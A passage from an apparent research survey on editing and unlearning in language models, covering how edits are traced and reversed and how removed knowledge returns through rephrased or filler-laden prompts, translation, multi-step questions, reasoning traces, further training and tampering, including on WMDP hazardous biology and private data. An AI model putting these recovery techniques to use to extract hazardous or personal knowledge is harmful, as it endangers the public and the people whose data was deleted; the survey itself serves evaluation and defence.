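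To identify the new answer, the researchers trained part of the model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with the object the edit had inserted, and then tested it on matrices from other edits. For ROME and a close variant, it identified the new object in 88 to 99.7 per cent of cases across four models, and accuracy fell only slightly for kinds of facts absent from the training examples. For MEMIT, accuracy was 91 per cent with Qwen 2.5 and 66 per cent with Mistral. For AlphaEdit, it was only 2 to 3 per cent, which the researchers attribute to a less exaggerated preference for the new answer.

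This method is useful for finding a planted falsehood but reveals little about a deleted secret. If a company has replaced a phone number with a refusal, the method would at best identify the refusal. The researchers also made their 600 training examples by editing the original model. Someone with only the edited copy would have to make the examples from that copy, and the existing edit might interfere.

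Undoing an edit needs no training and no knowledge of the edited fact. The method removes the largest components of the edited matrix, on the assumption that they contain most of the edit. The researchers tested it on 310 separate ROME edits and measured how often the model's next token matched the original model's. The best results after the reversal were 94.5 per cent for GPT2-XL, 80 per cent for both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 per cent for Qwen 2.5, compared with 1 per cent or less before it. Llama 3 performed as well on six general language tasks after the reversal as before it.

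The success rate was lower for MEMIT, at 55 per cent in Qwen 2.5 and 75 per cent in Mistral. AlphaEdit's edits were reversible 81 per cent of the time in GPT2-XL and 64 per cent in Llama 3, but reversing them required removing far more of each edited matrix. The best result in Llama 3 came from removing the 2,162 largest pieces of every edited matrix, which seems closer to disabling those matrices than to finding the edit. The original next token still returned often, which suggests that other parts of the model can supply much of the prediction without them.

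Editing more facts didn't reliably hide the trace. After 1,000 simultaneous AlphaEdit edits, the best results were 81 per cent in GPT2-XL and 63 per cent in Llama 3, almost the same as for single edits. For MEMIT, the best results fell to 67 per cent in Mistral and 47 per cent in Qwen 2.5.

However, the score overstates what a stranger would learn, because the next token often isn't the fact. In one example, an edit makes Qwen 2.5 name London as the place where the music producer Bruce Fairbairn died. Both the original model and the model after the reversal continue "passed away at" with "the age of", which counts as a success even though neither names a place. In another example, an edit makes Llama 3 say that Charles Montague Cooke, Jr. came from Jasper, and the reversal restores the original answer, Honolulu. Only the second kind of success would expose a secret, but the reported percentages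 combine the two.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

A user who finds a falsehood in an edited model may want to remove it without losing the model's legitimate corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make this possible in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*. Their method starts with only the edited model and a list of facts already identified as edited. It learns which entries within the largest pieces of the matrix matter for the listed facts, and shrinks those entries while trying to leave everything else unchanged. As a guide, it uses the predictions of a model with those pieces removed entirely.

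The main experiments changed 100 facts and then tried to reverse 50 of them. The table gives CounterFact results for two combinations. The column on reversed facts shows how often the next token matches the original model's, and the column on kept edits shows how often it still matches the edited model's.

| Model, editor and treatment | Reversed facts (%) | Kept edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME: no reversal | 21 | 100 |
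| Removing all the largest pieces | 95 | 21 |
| Selective reversal | 96 | 74 |
| Editing the chosen facts again | 85 | 85 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit: no reversal | 26 | 100 |
| Removing all the largest pieces | 51 | 35 |
| Selective reversal | 50 | 57 |
| Editing the chosen facts again | 51 | 79 |

The selective method works well for ROME in GPT2-XL. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, it loses many of the edits it should keep, while editing the chosen facts again reverses them just as successfully and preserves more of the other edits. On zsRE, the selective method often does better. With ROME in GPT2-XL, for instance, it kept 77 per cent of the other edits, compared with 47 per cent for editing again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are separable when there are not too many of them, which fits the results for GPT2-XL better than those for Llama 3.

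Selectivity matters to someone repairing a model, but hardly at all to someone looking for a deleted phone number. That person can remove every edit and ignore the damage, as long as the model still answers the one question. The table suggests that this would work about as well as removing edits selectively.

A developer who has never released the original weights would probably choose AlphaEdit over ROME on this evidence, because AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to trace and somewhat harder to reverse. That advantage disappears once the original weights are available, since Sun and colleagues identified nearly all the subjects of AlphaEdit's edits by comparing the original and edited weights. The reversal experiments undid edits that replaced one answer with another. An edit that inserts a refusal might leave a different trace, so the success rates from those experiments don't carry over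 directly to deletion.

### Repair and concealment

The trace that exposes a deletion also lets users check a model for unwanted changes. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* removed increasing numbers of the largest pieces from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. Edited GPT-J models gave 2.46 on average, and the unedited model gave 1.37. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, with 1.84 for edited models and 1.36 for the unedited one. A user could run this test without knowing the edited fact or having the original weights, but with gaps of this size it would not be conclusive for every model.

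Sun and colleagues see a similar use for their attack. A regulator with both versions of a model could check whether an update contains only the corrections the developer has announced, and the researchers suggest making such audits a standard requirement. Their own defence, however, would make these audits harder. They prove that, under their assumptions, nobody can tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether a developer has used decoys. A company could therefore use decoys to hide the names of people who had asked for deletion, and someone planting falsehoods could use them to hide the subjects of his edits. An auditor might avoid the problem by requiring the developer to disclose the edits privately, but this would not help with an anonymous upload.

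## Unlearning a whole topic and questioning the model in other ways

Editing needs a subject, a relation and an object, and nobody can list everything a model knows about virology in that form. Most unlearning methods start from text instead. The developer collects a forget set, such as papers on the topic or the books of one author, and a retain set of ordinary text, and trains the model on both with opposite aims. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as

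minimize ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r).

Here θ stands for the weights. The loss ℓ_f falls as the model forgets the forget set D_f, ℓ_r falls as the model performs better on the retain set D_r, and λ sets the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in the ℓ_f they use.

### What the training aims at

The simplest choice is gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes the text in the training set more probable, and gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always fall further, and the model often ends up writing nonsense. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Its loss is

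ℓ_NPO = E[ −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) ) ],

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text y after the prompt x, π_0(y|x) is the same probability in the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is a positive constant, and E is the average over the forget set. Writing r for the ratio of the two probabilities, the loss for one text simplifies to

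(2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

The loss falls as r falls, so training makes the text less probable than it was in the original model. For each text, the gradient is the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β = 1, it has halved by the time the probability is a third of its original value, and it approaches zero as the text becomes very improbable, so training then has little further effect on that text.

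RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the hidden states inside the model. Its loss is

ℓ_RMU = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² ],

where M_θ(x) is the hidden state in a chosen middle layer when the model reads a forget text x, u is a random vector and c sets its length. In words, training pulls the hidden state towards a meaningless value whenever the topic comes up, so the later layers have little to work with. A second term keeps the hidden states for ordinary text close to their original values. A related method, representation rerouting (RR), pushes the hidden states on the topic away from their original direction instead of towards a random one.

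Other methods train the model to refuse. They use either the ordinary training loss with "I don't know" as the correct answer, or preference training that favors that reply. Fan and colleagues also count ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) among these methods. It trains the model to answer as the original model would if prompted to play a novice in the subject.

None of these losses compares the model with one that never saw the topic, and all of them can fall while the knowledge stays in the weights. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none of the method families they reviewed matches a retrained reference model. Experimenters have to question the model to find out how far the suppression reaches beyond the texts used in training.

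### Picking an option and writing an answer

On WMDP's multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, experimenters normally count whichever letter from A to D the model scores highest as its answer, even if the model would have written something else. Fan and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested the resulting models this way on WMDP's biology questions. They then let the models write their own answers and had a separate model judge whether each reply implied the correct one.

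Judged by the answer letters they choose, the NPO and RMU models look almost identical, with 28 and 27 per cent correct, close to chance. But in one example, the NPO model's reply repeated a meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote a vague phrase that didn't answer the question. NPO had lowered the scores the model gives all four letters to nearly the same value, far below those of some meaningless tokens, whereas RMU had kept the letters' scores in their usual range and changed their order. NPO also did more damage to other abilities. Its model scored 46 per cent on MMLU, the general knowledge test, against 60 for RMU, and did much worse on written tasks that involved solving mathematical problems or following instructions.

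Refusal methods show the opposite pattern. On multiple-choice questions, they seem to have forgotten much less than the other methods, but some of them, especially preference training, do considerably better when the model writes its own reply. This makes sense because "I don't know" can be a model's most probable reply even if the model still ranks the right letter above the other three.

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests give too narrow a view and have made refusal methods look worse than they are. That is fair for a model people can use only through a company's website. But someone who has downloaded the model can read the scores it gives the answer letters as easily as the experimenters did, so an open-weight model should be judged by the worse of the two results. The written test was also less open than its name suggests, because each prompt began with two sample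 answers that showed the model how to reply with one of the listed options. It also counted a reply of pure nonsense as successful forgetting.

### Rephrased questions and filler text

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, kept the multiple-choice format but changed the wording. They tested eight unlearning methods on the biology questions, using versions of Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 with seven or eight billion parameters. A language model rewrote each question as a conversation or a poem, removed its technical terms, replaced them with letters such as X and Y, or translated the question into one of about a dozen languages. Other versions put a passage of irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi before the unchanged question.

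Most of the rewordings had little effect. The original Zephyr answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and both RMU and ELM brought that down to about 30 per cent. RMU's score stayed near 30 under every rewording. ELM's did too in most cases, but the Hindi filler raised it to 57.3 per cent, restoring most of the lost accuracy. The same filler raised ELM's score from 29 to 47 per cent in Mistral and from 34 to 59 in the base version of Llama 3. Latin and English filler raised ELM's score in Zephyr only to about 39 per cent. Translating the question itself into Hindi left ELM at 28 per cent, so the recovery came from putting unfamiliar text in front of a question in ordinary English. Jang and colleagues don't know why this works.

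Probes trained to read the right answer from the hidden states found nothing useful after RMU. They did find the answer in the ELM model with the Hindi filler, which means the filler had restored the model's recall and not just its tendency to reply.

RMU, RR and a method called PB&J held up under all the rewordings and kept most of the model's general ability. Gradient difference, TAR, RepNoise and a variant of RMU with adversarial training also held up, but they reduced the model's general ability, so some of their apparent robustness may come from the model being worse at answering questions in general. The test of general ability had only 100 questions, too few to rank methods with similar scores.

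RMU's average score of 30 per cent hides a difference between the questions Zephyr answered with a valid letter and those it didn't. It gave a valid letter for only 37 per cent of the questions, and on those it was right 39 per cent of the time. On the rest, the letter with the highest score was right 25 per cent of the time, no better than a guess. A user can see which replies are well formed and trust those more. Perhaps these were just the easier questions, which a model with no training in the subject would also get right more often than chance.

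"Held up" here means that a fixed list of rewordings did not bring back the right answers. Fan and colleagues also searched automatically for text that brings them back when added to the prompt. Against this attack, RMU and its relatives were generally weak, and ELM had almost no resistance. NPO and gradient difference did better, though Fan and colleagues suspect that models unlearned with these methods had partly lost the ability to express anything. The gap between fixed and searched prompts resembles the one between random and selected tokenizations in edited models.

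### The same fact in another language

Translation had little effect in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, but a low score on a translated question is hard to interpret because the model may just be bad at that language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They trained models from three families on TOFU's invented authors and on stories and biographies from another benchmark, in one of 27 languages at a time, and produced a retrained reference model for each model. They then unlearned the facts in the training language and asked about them in up to 173 others.

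Their measure compares three probabilities of the correct answer: p_B before unlearning, p_U after it, and p_R in the retrained reference model. The share of the knowledge still accessible is

R = (p_U − p_R) / (p_B − p_R),

and 1 − R is the share removed. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one at the same point, when it had removed about 95 per cent in the language of unlearning. The table gives averages in per cent.

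| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that omits the comparison with the original model. Gradient difference removes the most, but its score of 110.5 means the right answer became less probable than in a model never trained on the fact. An attacker could infer from this that someone had deleted the fact, as in the MUSE privacy test.

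These percentages make the leak look larger than it usually is. Training on a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the same language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. RMU leaves about a third of that last gain, which is about 0.03 in probability on average. Single cases can be far worse. Skow and colleagues unlearned one author's genre with Hindi questions written in Latin letters, and the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi script, the probability of the same answer fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Two English wordings of a single question also had different probabilities after unlearning, 0.827 and 0.621.

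*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests why forgetting spreads between some languages and not others. A model seems to translate questions from different languages into partly shared internal concepts, and unlearning transfers better between languages that share more of these concepts (correlation 0.50). *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that many facts that seemed lost when answers had to match exactly still left clear signs when answers were scored by similarity of meaning.

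An obvious fix is to unlearn in more languages. Skow and colleagues tested every combination of three languages out of six. On average, this still left 25 to 54 per cent of the knowledge accessible in the other three, depending on the model and the set of languages. They also developed a method for choosing the three languages, which reduced the knowledge left by 8 to 27 per cent relative to an average choice. Even with this method, when the models wrote answers in all six languages, they revealed the complete fact about a quarter of the time and at least part of it about half of the time. Unlearning in every language did more damage to other facts and to the models' writing, the same conflict seen with repeated edits.

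Oddly, RMU leaks the most here but hardly at all in the tests by Jang and colleagues. One possible reason is that RMU can learn to react to the recognizable vocabulary of a broad topic, while an invented author's genre has no such vocabulary. Another is that the models of Skow and colleagues had just memorized the facts in one language, while WMDP covers knowledge from the original training. Nobody seems to have separated these two explanations, and the first would be more worrying for the woman's phone number.

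### Questions that need several steps

A user can also ask for something that follows from the deleted fact. Suppose a developer has removed the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. A user can ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, but the model has to retrieve the country to work out the answer.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote such questions in six logical forms, about world facts and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and on two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion. Their score is the relative loss of accuracy,

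1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before),

so 100 per cent means that the model no longer answers any question of that form, and a negative score means that it answers more of them than before. These are results for Llama 3.1. A chain is a question like the one about Louis Joseph. A backward question starts from a consequence that turned out false and asks what must be false as a result, and an elimination question rules out the alternatives.

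| Method | Direct question | Chain | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to the important words in the forget set. The clearest result is for NPO, where most direct questions fail but most backward ones still work. Otherwise, which form of question is harder to suppress varies with the method and model. Gradient ascent suppresses backward questions better than direct ones, and so does NPO in the smaller Qwen3 model (51.9 against 28.4 per cent). Qian and colleagues infer that some forms of reasoning resist unlearning much more than others. This holds for particular combinations of model and method, but a developer can't use it to choose a single hardest form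 of question and test only that.

Some of the surviving answers may be guesses rather than leaks. A model that has never heard of Louis Joseph might guess Europe from his name, and an elimination question leaves fewer answers to choose from. Qian and colleagues compare each model with an earlier version of itself, not with a model that never learned the facts, so their score doesn't separate remembered answers from good guesses. The same problem occurs even with direct questions. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set still gave a considerable number of the "forgotten" answers, probably because the invented authors resemble one another.

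Qian and colleagues also tried random sampling instead of greedy decoding. After gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42 per cent of the answers that Llama 3.1 had apparently forgotten for direct questions, and 56 per cent for multi-step ones. The figures were 49 and 59 per cent after NPO, and 74 and 76 per cent after RMU. Some of these recoveries must also be due to chance.

### Models that reason before they answer

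A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a trace, before its final answer, and users of an open-weight model can read the whole trace. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Even where the final answers suggested successful forgetting, 19.7 per cent of the traces on WMDP questions still contained relevant knowledge. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines unlearning for these models as removing knowledge from both the trace and the answer.

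The trace may also help the model to recall the fact. *ShadowBench* (2026) made a model unlearn Elon Musk. The overlap between its replies and the original text fell sharply after one pass through the training data, but the model kept naming him in its traces when it solved indirect questions, until further training damaged its general abilities. The researchers then told a reasoning model not to mention the person's name while thinking about 50 questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 per cent, which they call direct causal evidence that the name serves as a bridge to the fact. The effect is probably real but smaller than 37 percentage points. The test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so it would have got some wrong on a second attempt anyway, and an awkward instruction can by itself distract a model.

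Leaks in traces are also hard to measure because a judge that knows the forgotten answer will find hints that an outsider could not use. In *CiPO* (2026), for example, a second model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a trace hints at the answer, and its instructions include that answer. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) also warns that such measurements can mislead, and reports one run in which suppressing the trace raised the accuracy of the final answers to the maximum. Hiding the reasoning is therefore no substitute for removing the fact, and a user with the weights can compare the results with the trace on and off.

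### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

All these tests look for knowledge that remains in the weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning can fail even when none remains. Language models can learn and apply new concepts from their prompt without any change to their weights, so a user can supply the removed knowledge there.

Their example uses animals. A model knows that something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer removes the tiger, perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals, and a user can write that a "tiger" is a big striped cat and carry on as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove stripes too, and then the model could no longer recognize a zebra.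 In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed knowledge, and the claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

They stress that this also applies to exact unlearning, since a model never trained on anything about tigers can learn about them from the prompt in the same way. They conclude that developers also need filters that catch attempts to reintroduce the knowledge. This is sensible advice for a hosted model, but filters can't solve the problem for an open-weight model because the user can remove them.

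The paper is short and contains no experiments, and the approximate equality is its most doubtful claim. Restoring the tiger takes one sentence. If a developer has removed a large body of technical detail, though, the user has to find that detail, judge whether it is correct and supply it, and the model then has to use it as well as if it had learned it in training. A user who can do all this already has much of the knowledge, so the model mainly adds skill in putting it together. The argument shows that unlearning can't guarantee that a model is useless for some purpose, but it doesn't show how much work unlearning adds for a user. That extra work may still be a substantial obstacle for people with little training.

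Shumailov and colleagues also say that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never having trained on it. This is true of removal, but a developer may also want to stop the model from using a document on the topic that someone pastes into the prompt. RMU might do this, because it disturbs the model's hidden states when the model reads about the topic. A model retrained without the topic would not have this obstacle. If RMU did block use of the document, suppressing knowledge would protect better in this case than removing it, at least until someone undid the suppression.

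The argument is very weak for private facts, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from it. The stranger who wants the woman's phone number can't put it in the prompt, because he doesn't have it. The patient whose illness a model can infer from an age and address is an intermediate case, because the prompt supplies part of the missing information.

This is a reason to disagree with Shankar and colleagues about priorities. In their table of threats, defending against hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, while for memorized personal data it is enough to weaken the model's internal representations. For open-weight models, true forgetting seems at least as necessary for personal data. Someone with a textbook could still use a model on a dangerous topic that it had truly forgotten. But true forgetting would protect a phone number that exists nowhere else, whereas a weakened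 trace of that number might still be enough to find it.

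## Further training brings unlearned knowledge back

Users can supply the deleted material in a prompt if they have it. Otherwise, they can train the published model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns, which researchers call relearning. This is the hardest test for an open-weight model because further training can reverse the changes that unlearning made to the weights, while prompts and alternative tokenizations leave the weights unchanged.

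Because further training can also teach a model new facts, a fair test needs a control, which is a model without the knowledge that gets exactly the same further training. Write a(M) for the share of forgotten questions that a model M answers correctly, and T(M) for the same model after further training. If M_U is the unlearned model and M_R the retrained reference model, the knowledge that survived the unlearning is

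a(T(M_U)) − a(T(M_R)).

Suppose further training raises the unlearned model's score from 10 to 60 per cent. If the reference model also reaches 60, the training taught both models the answers. If the reference model stays at 10, the unlearned model's 50-point gain came from knowledge still in its weights.

### Forgotten images that came back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main networks sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes such as airplanes. The forget set contained 500 of the 50,000 training images, drawn either from the airplane class alone or from the whole collection.

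A network usually classifies typical images, including most randomly chosen ones, correctly without having been trained on them, so there is nothing to relearn. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on atypical images, which a network often classifies correctly only because it has memorized them.

The retrained reference network classified just under half of the atypical airplanes correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy to about the same level, so they would have passed a test at that point. The researchers then trained all the networks further, using only retained images. The reference network's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent in networks unlearned with some of the methods, including random relabelling, circuit breakers (the rerouting method RR, adapted to images) and SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs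 on the forget set away from the original ones.

The retained images didn't teach the reference network the missing answers, so they can't have taught them to the unlearned networks either. The influence of the forgotten images must still have been in the unlearned networks' weights. This is the cleanest evidence of dormant knowledge so far. It also shows a problem with the weaker definition of unlearning, which compares only outputs, because these networks matched the reference on the forget set and were still very different from it.

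This result is about image classifiers, though, not language models. A classifier chooses one of a few labels, so further training brought back the right label for a memorized picture rather than a fact or a passage of text. The attacker also had the retained training images, and the effect was somewhat weaker with new images of the same kind. Most developers of open-weight language models keep their training data private, so an attacker would have to work with similar text. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, can also be enough to bring knowledge back in an unlearned language model, but it had no such effect on these classifiers. Still, a model usually has to memorize an atypical image, as it does the woman's phone number.

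### Related text as a reminder

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on language models in which the attacker has the unlearned model but not the original or the complete forget set. The attacker trains the model on text that is related to the deleted knowledge but doesn't contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to recite paragraphs from a Harry Potter novel, then applied unlearning to those paragraphs. They then trained the model further on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4. They tested the model by giving it the first half of each of 15 passages and scoring how much its continuations overlapped with the book, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning.

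A second experiment used the hazardous topics in WMDP, with further training on general public information related to 15 of the benchmark's questions. GPT-4 then rated the model's written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model scored 5.92. In the table, "KL" is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text.

| Unlearning method | Novel, after unlearning | Novel, after further training | WMDP, after unlearning | WMDP, after further training |
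|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| KL | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.19 | 6.14 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 5.87 |

The result for the novel has a good control, a Llama 2 model that had never been through the recitation training. It scored 0.145 before the further training and 0.141 after it. The model therefore learned nothing about the book's wording from the facts about the characters, so the unlearned models must have kept the passages.

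For WMDP there is no such control, because Zephyr learned biology in its original training, and nobody has a version that didn't. Hu and colleagues made sure that the new text contained no direct answers, but it may have helped indirectly. Part of the rise in ratings may also be recovered fluency, since unlearned models often wrote nonsense, which scores 1 whatever they know. A multiple-choice test suggests that fluency isn't the whole explanation. After gradient ascent, Zephyr answered 24.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on related text raised this to 47.8 per cent, while training on gibberish left it at 25.1 per cent.

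Further training only partly reversed RMU. It raised the model's multiple-choice score from 31 to 48 per cent, close to the original 52, but the written answers barely improved because the model kept repeating the same token. When the researchers first wiped the layer that RMU had altered and then trained the model, the rating for its written answers rose to 4.84. An attacker would need to know which layer to wipe, but may be able to guess it from the published method, even without the original weights.

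A smaller experiment suggests that unlearned facts return more easily if they appeared more often in the text the model memorized. Hu and colleagues had a Llama 2 model memorize lists of first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They unlearned the lists and then trained the model on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model continued with "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times, in 97 per cent if it had appeared five times, and in 23 per cent if it had appeared three times. If the pair had appeared only once, "Mark" never came back.

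On this evidence, a phone number that appeared on a single page would be harder to bring back than one copied across several sites. But the experiment used one kind of reminder and a simple list of names, so it would be rash to rely on that. Longer unlearning also made knowledge harder to recover. When Hu and colleagues unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors only lightly, training on questions about an author's other books recovered the title of a missing book more than 70 per cent of the time.

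### Five input attacks and six kinds of tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared further training with other attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trying eleven attacks on the same 65 models. They made 64 of the models by using eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and saving each model at eight stages. The developers of the TAR method released the other model.

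Five of the attacks change only the input. Three of these search automatically for text that brings back right answers when added to a question, one has a second model improve a prompt by trial and error, and one uses a prompt written by a person. The other six tamper with the model. Two disturb its intermediate values while it runs, one removes weights that seem unimportant, and three train the model further, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it could not just push the model towards the right letter on one question.

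The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that the best version of each model answered correctly. The last column gives a score from 0 to 10 for conversation and written tasks.

| Method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
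| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

RR, RepNoise and PB&J look almost perfectly robust when tested only with prompts, but tampering restored most of the accuracy they had removed. The further training was very short, with at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. A single update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

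Che and colleagues had no reference model without the biology, and two of their attacks trained on biology papers, so the models may have learned some of the answers from those papers. This is probably not the main explanation, though. For every method that preserved the model's general abilities, further training recovered more than 30 points, or about 380 of WMDP's biology questions. A model seems unlikely to learn that many answers from 128 extracts in a few updates.

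They also tested whether tampering can predict how well a model will resist prompts that nobody has invented yet, using the five input attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of the two kinds of training on biology papers did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed another attack, whose details most of the team did not know. Further training did at least as well as this attack on 60 models.

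The gain from tampering was therefore a fairly reliable upper limit on the gain from these input attacks, but a poor estimate of it. For RR, the best input attack gained 2 points and the best tampering attack gained 40. Training on Wikipedia text and removing weights were better predictors, since their success rose and fell with that of the input attacks. Che and colleagues also predicted the success of the worst input attack from four other attacks, and the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering.

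All 65 models come from Llama 3, and the eight stages of one training run are hardly independent. None of the input attacks used alternative tokenizations, so the 64-out-of-65 result may not hold for attacks that do. Prediction is secondary for someone who publishes weights, because users can tamper with the model themselves.

### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

Hu and colleagues found that relearning works better when the new text is closer to the deleted knowledge. Their later benchmark, BLUR, sorts training text by how relevant its topic is. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text's structure matters more than its topic.

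Their first objection is that BLUR gives the model more updates from larger sets of text, because it measures recovery after one pass through each set. Recovery also goes up and down during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even the meaningless Latin of "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the characters.

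They then separated topic from structure, using TOFU's invented authors and a Llama 2 model. The knowledge to recover was the full names of authors the model had unlearned. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names, in the same form of words, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one into the other and calculated

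similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-structure set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. Training on the same-structure set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, it recovered names after a few updates, while training on the same-topic set, which was about the right authors, recovered none.

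This result is striking because only the set about the right authors contains their names. A model that had never known an author could not learn that author's exact name from questions about someone else, so the names that came back must already have been in the weights.

The explanation that Yoon, Hong and colleagues offer starts with the answers, most of which begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is". They compared the average loss on the words of this template with the loss on the name:

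loss ratio = L_template / L_name.

A higher loss means the model assigns the words a lower probability. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training was suppressing the stock phrase more than the name. Further training on other authors makes the phrase probable again, and the name then follows it.

This explanation fits TOFU very well, but TOFU is unusually uniform, and a forget set of books or scientific papers has no single template. The similarity measure counts characters, so both shared vocabulary and shared grammar raise it. In the Harry Potter part of BLUR, the three sets have similarities of 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182, which are too close to explain much. Hu and colleagues also found that training on gibberish did not help on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Structure seems to be the main cause where the deleted answers share a fixed form, but topic may still matter elsewhere.

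Personal data often has a fixed form. The stranger who wants the woman's number doesn't know enough about her to write related text, but he could easily write sentences that give invented numbers for invented people. If her number is still in the weights, the findings on TOFU suggest that training the model on such sentences might recover it more effectively than training on her biography.

### Training against simulated attacks

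*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR. It starts with an unlearned model, simulates further training by an attacker, and adjusts the weights so that the model still fails on the forbidden topic afterwards. TAR's developers claimed that these safeguards survive thousands of steps of further training.

Two other groups have since tested TAR. In experiments by Che and colleagues, it was by far the most resistant method, and only one of nine training attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the model treated with TAR often failed to write fluent text, and it scored 1.2 out of 10 on written tasks, against 7.8 for the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers after unlearning with other methods and found that it added no resistance. They had adapted TAR from language models to images, so this result is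 weaker evidence against its original use than the loss of fluency is.

### Unlearning in layers

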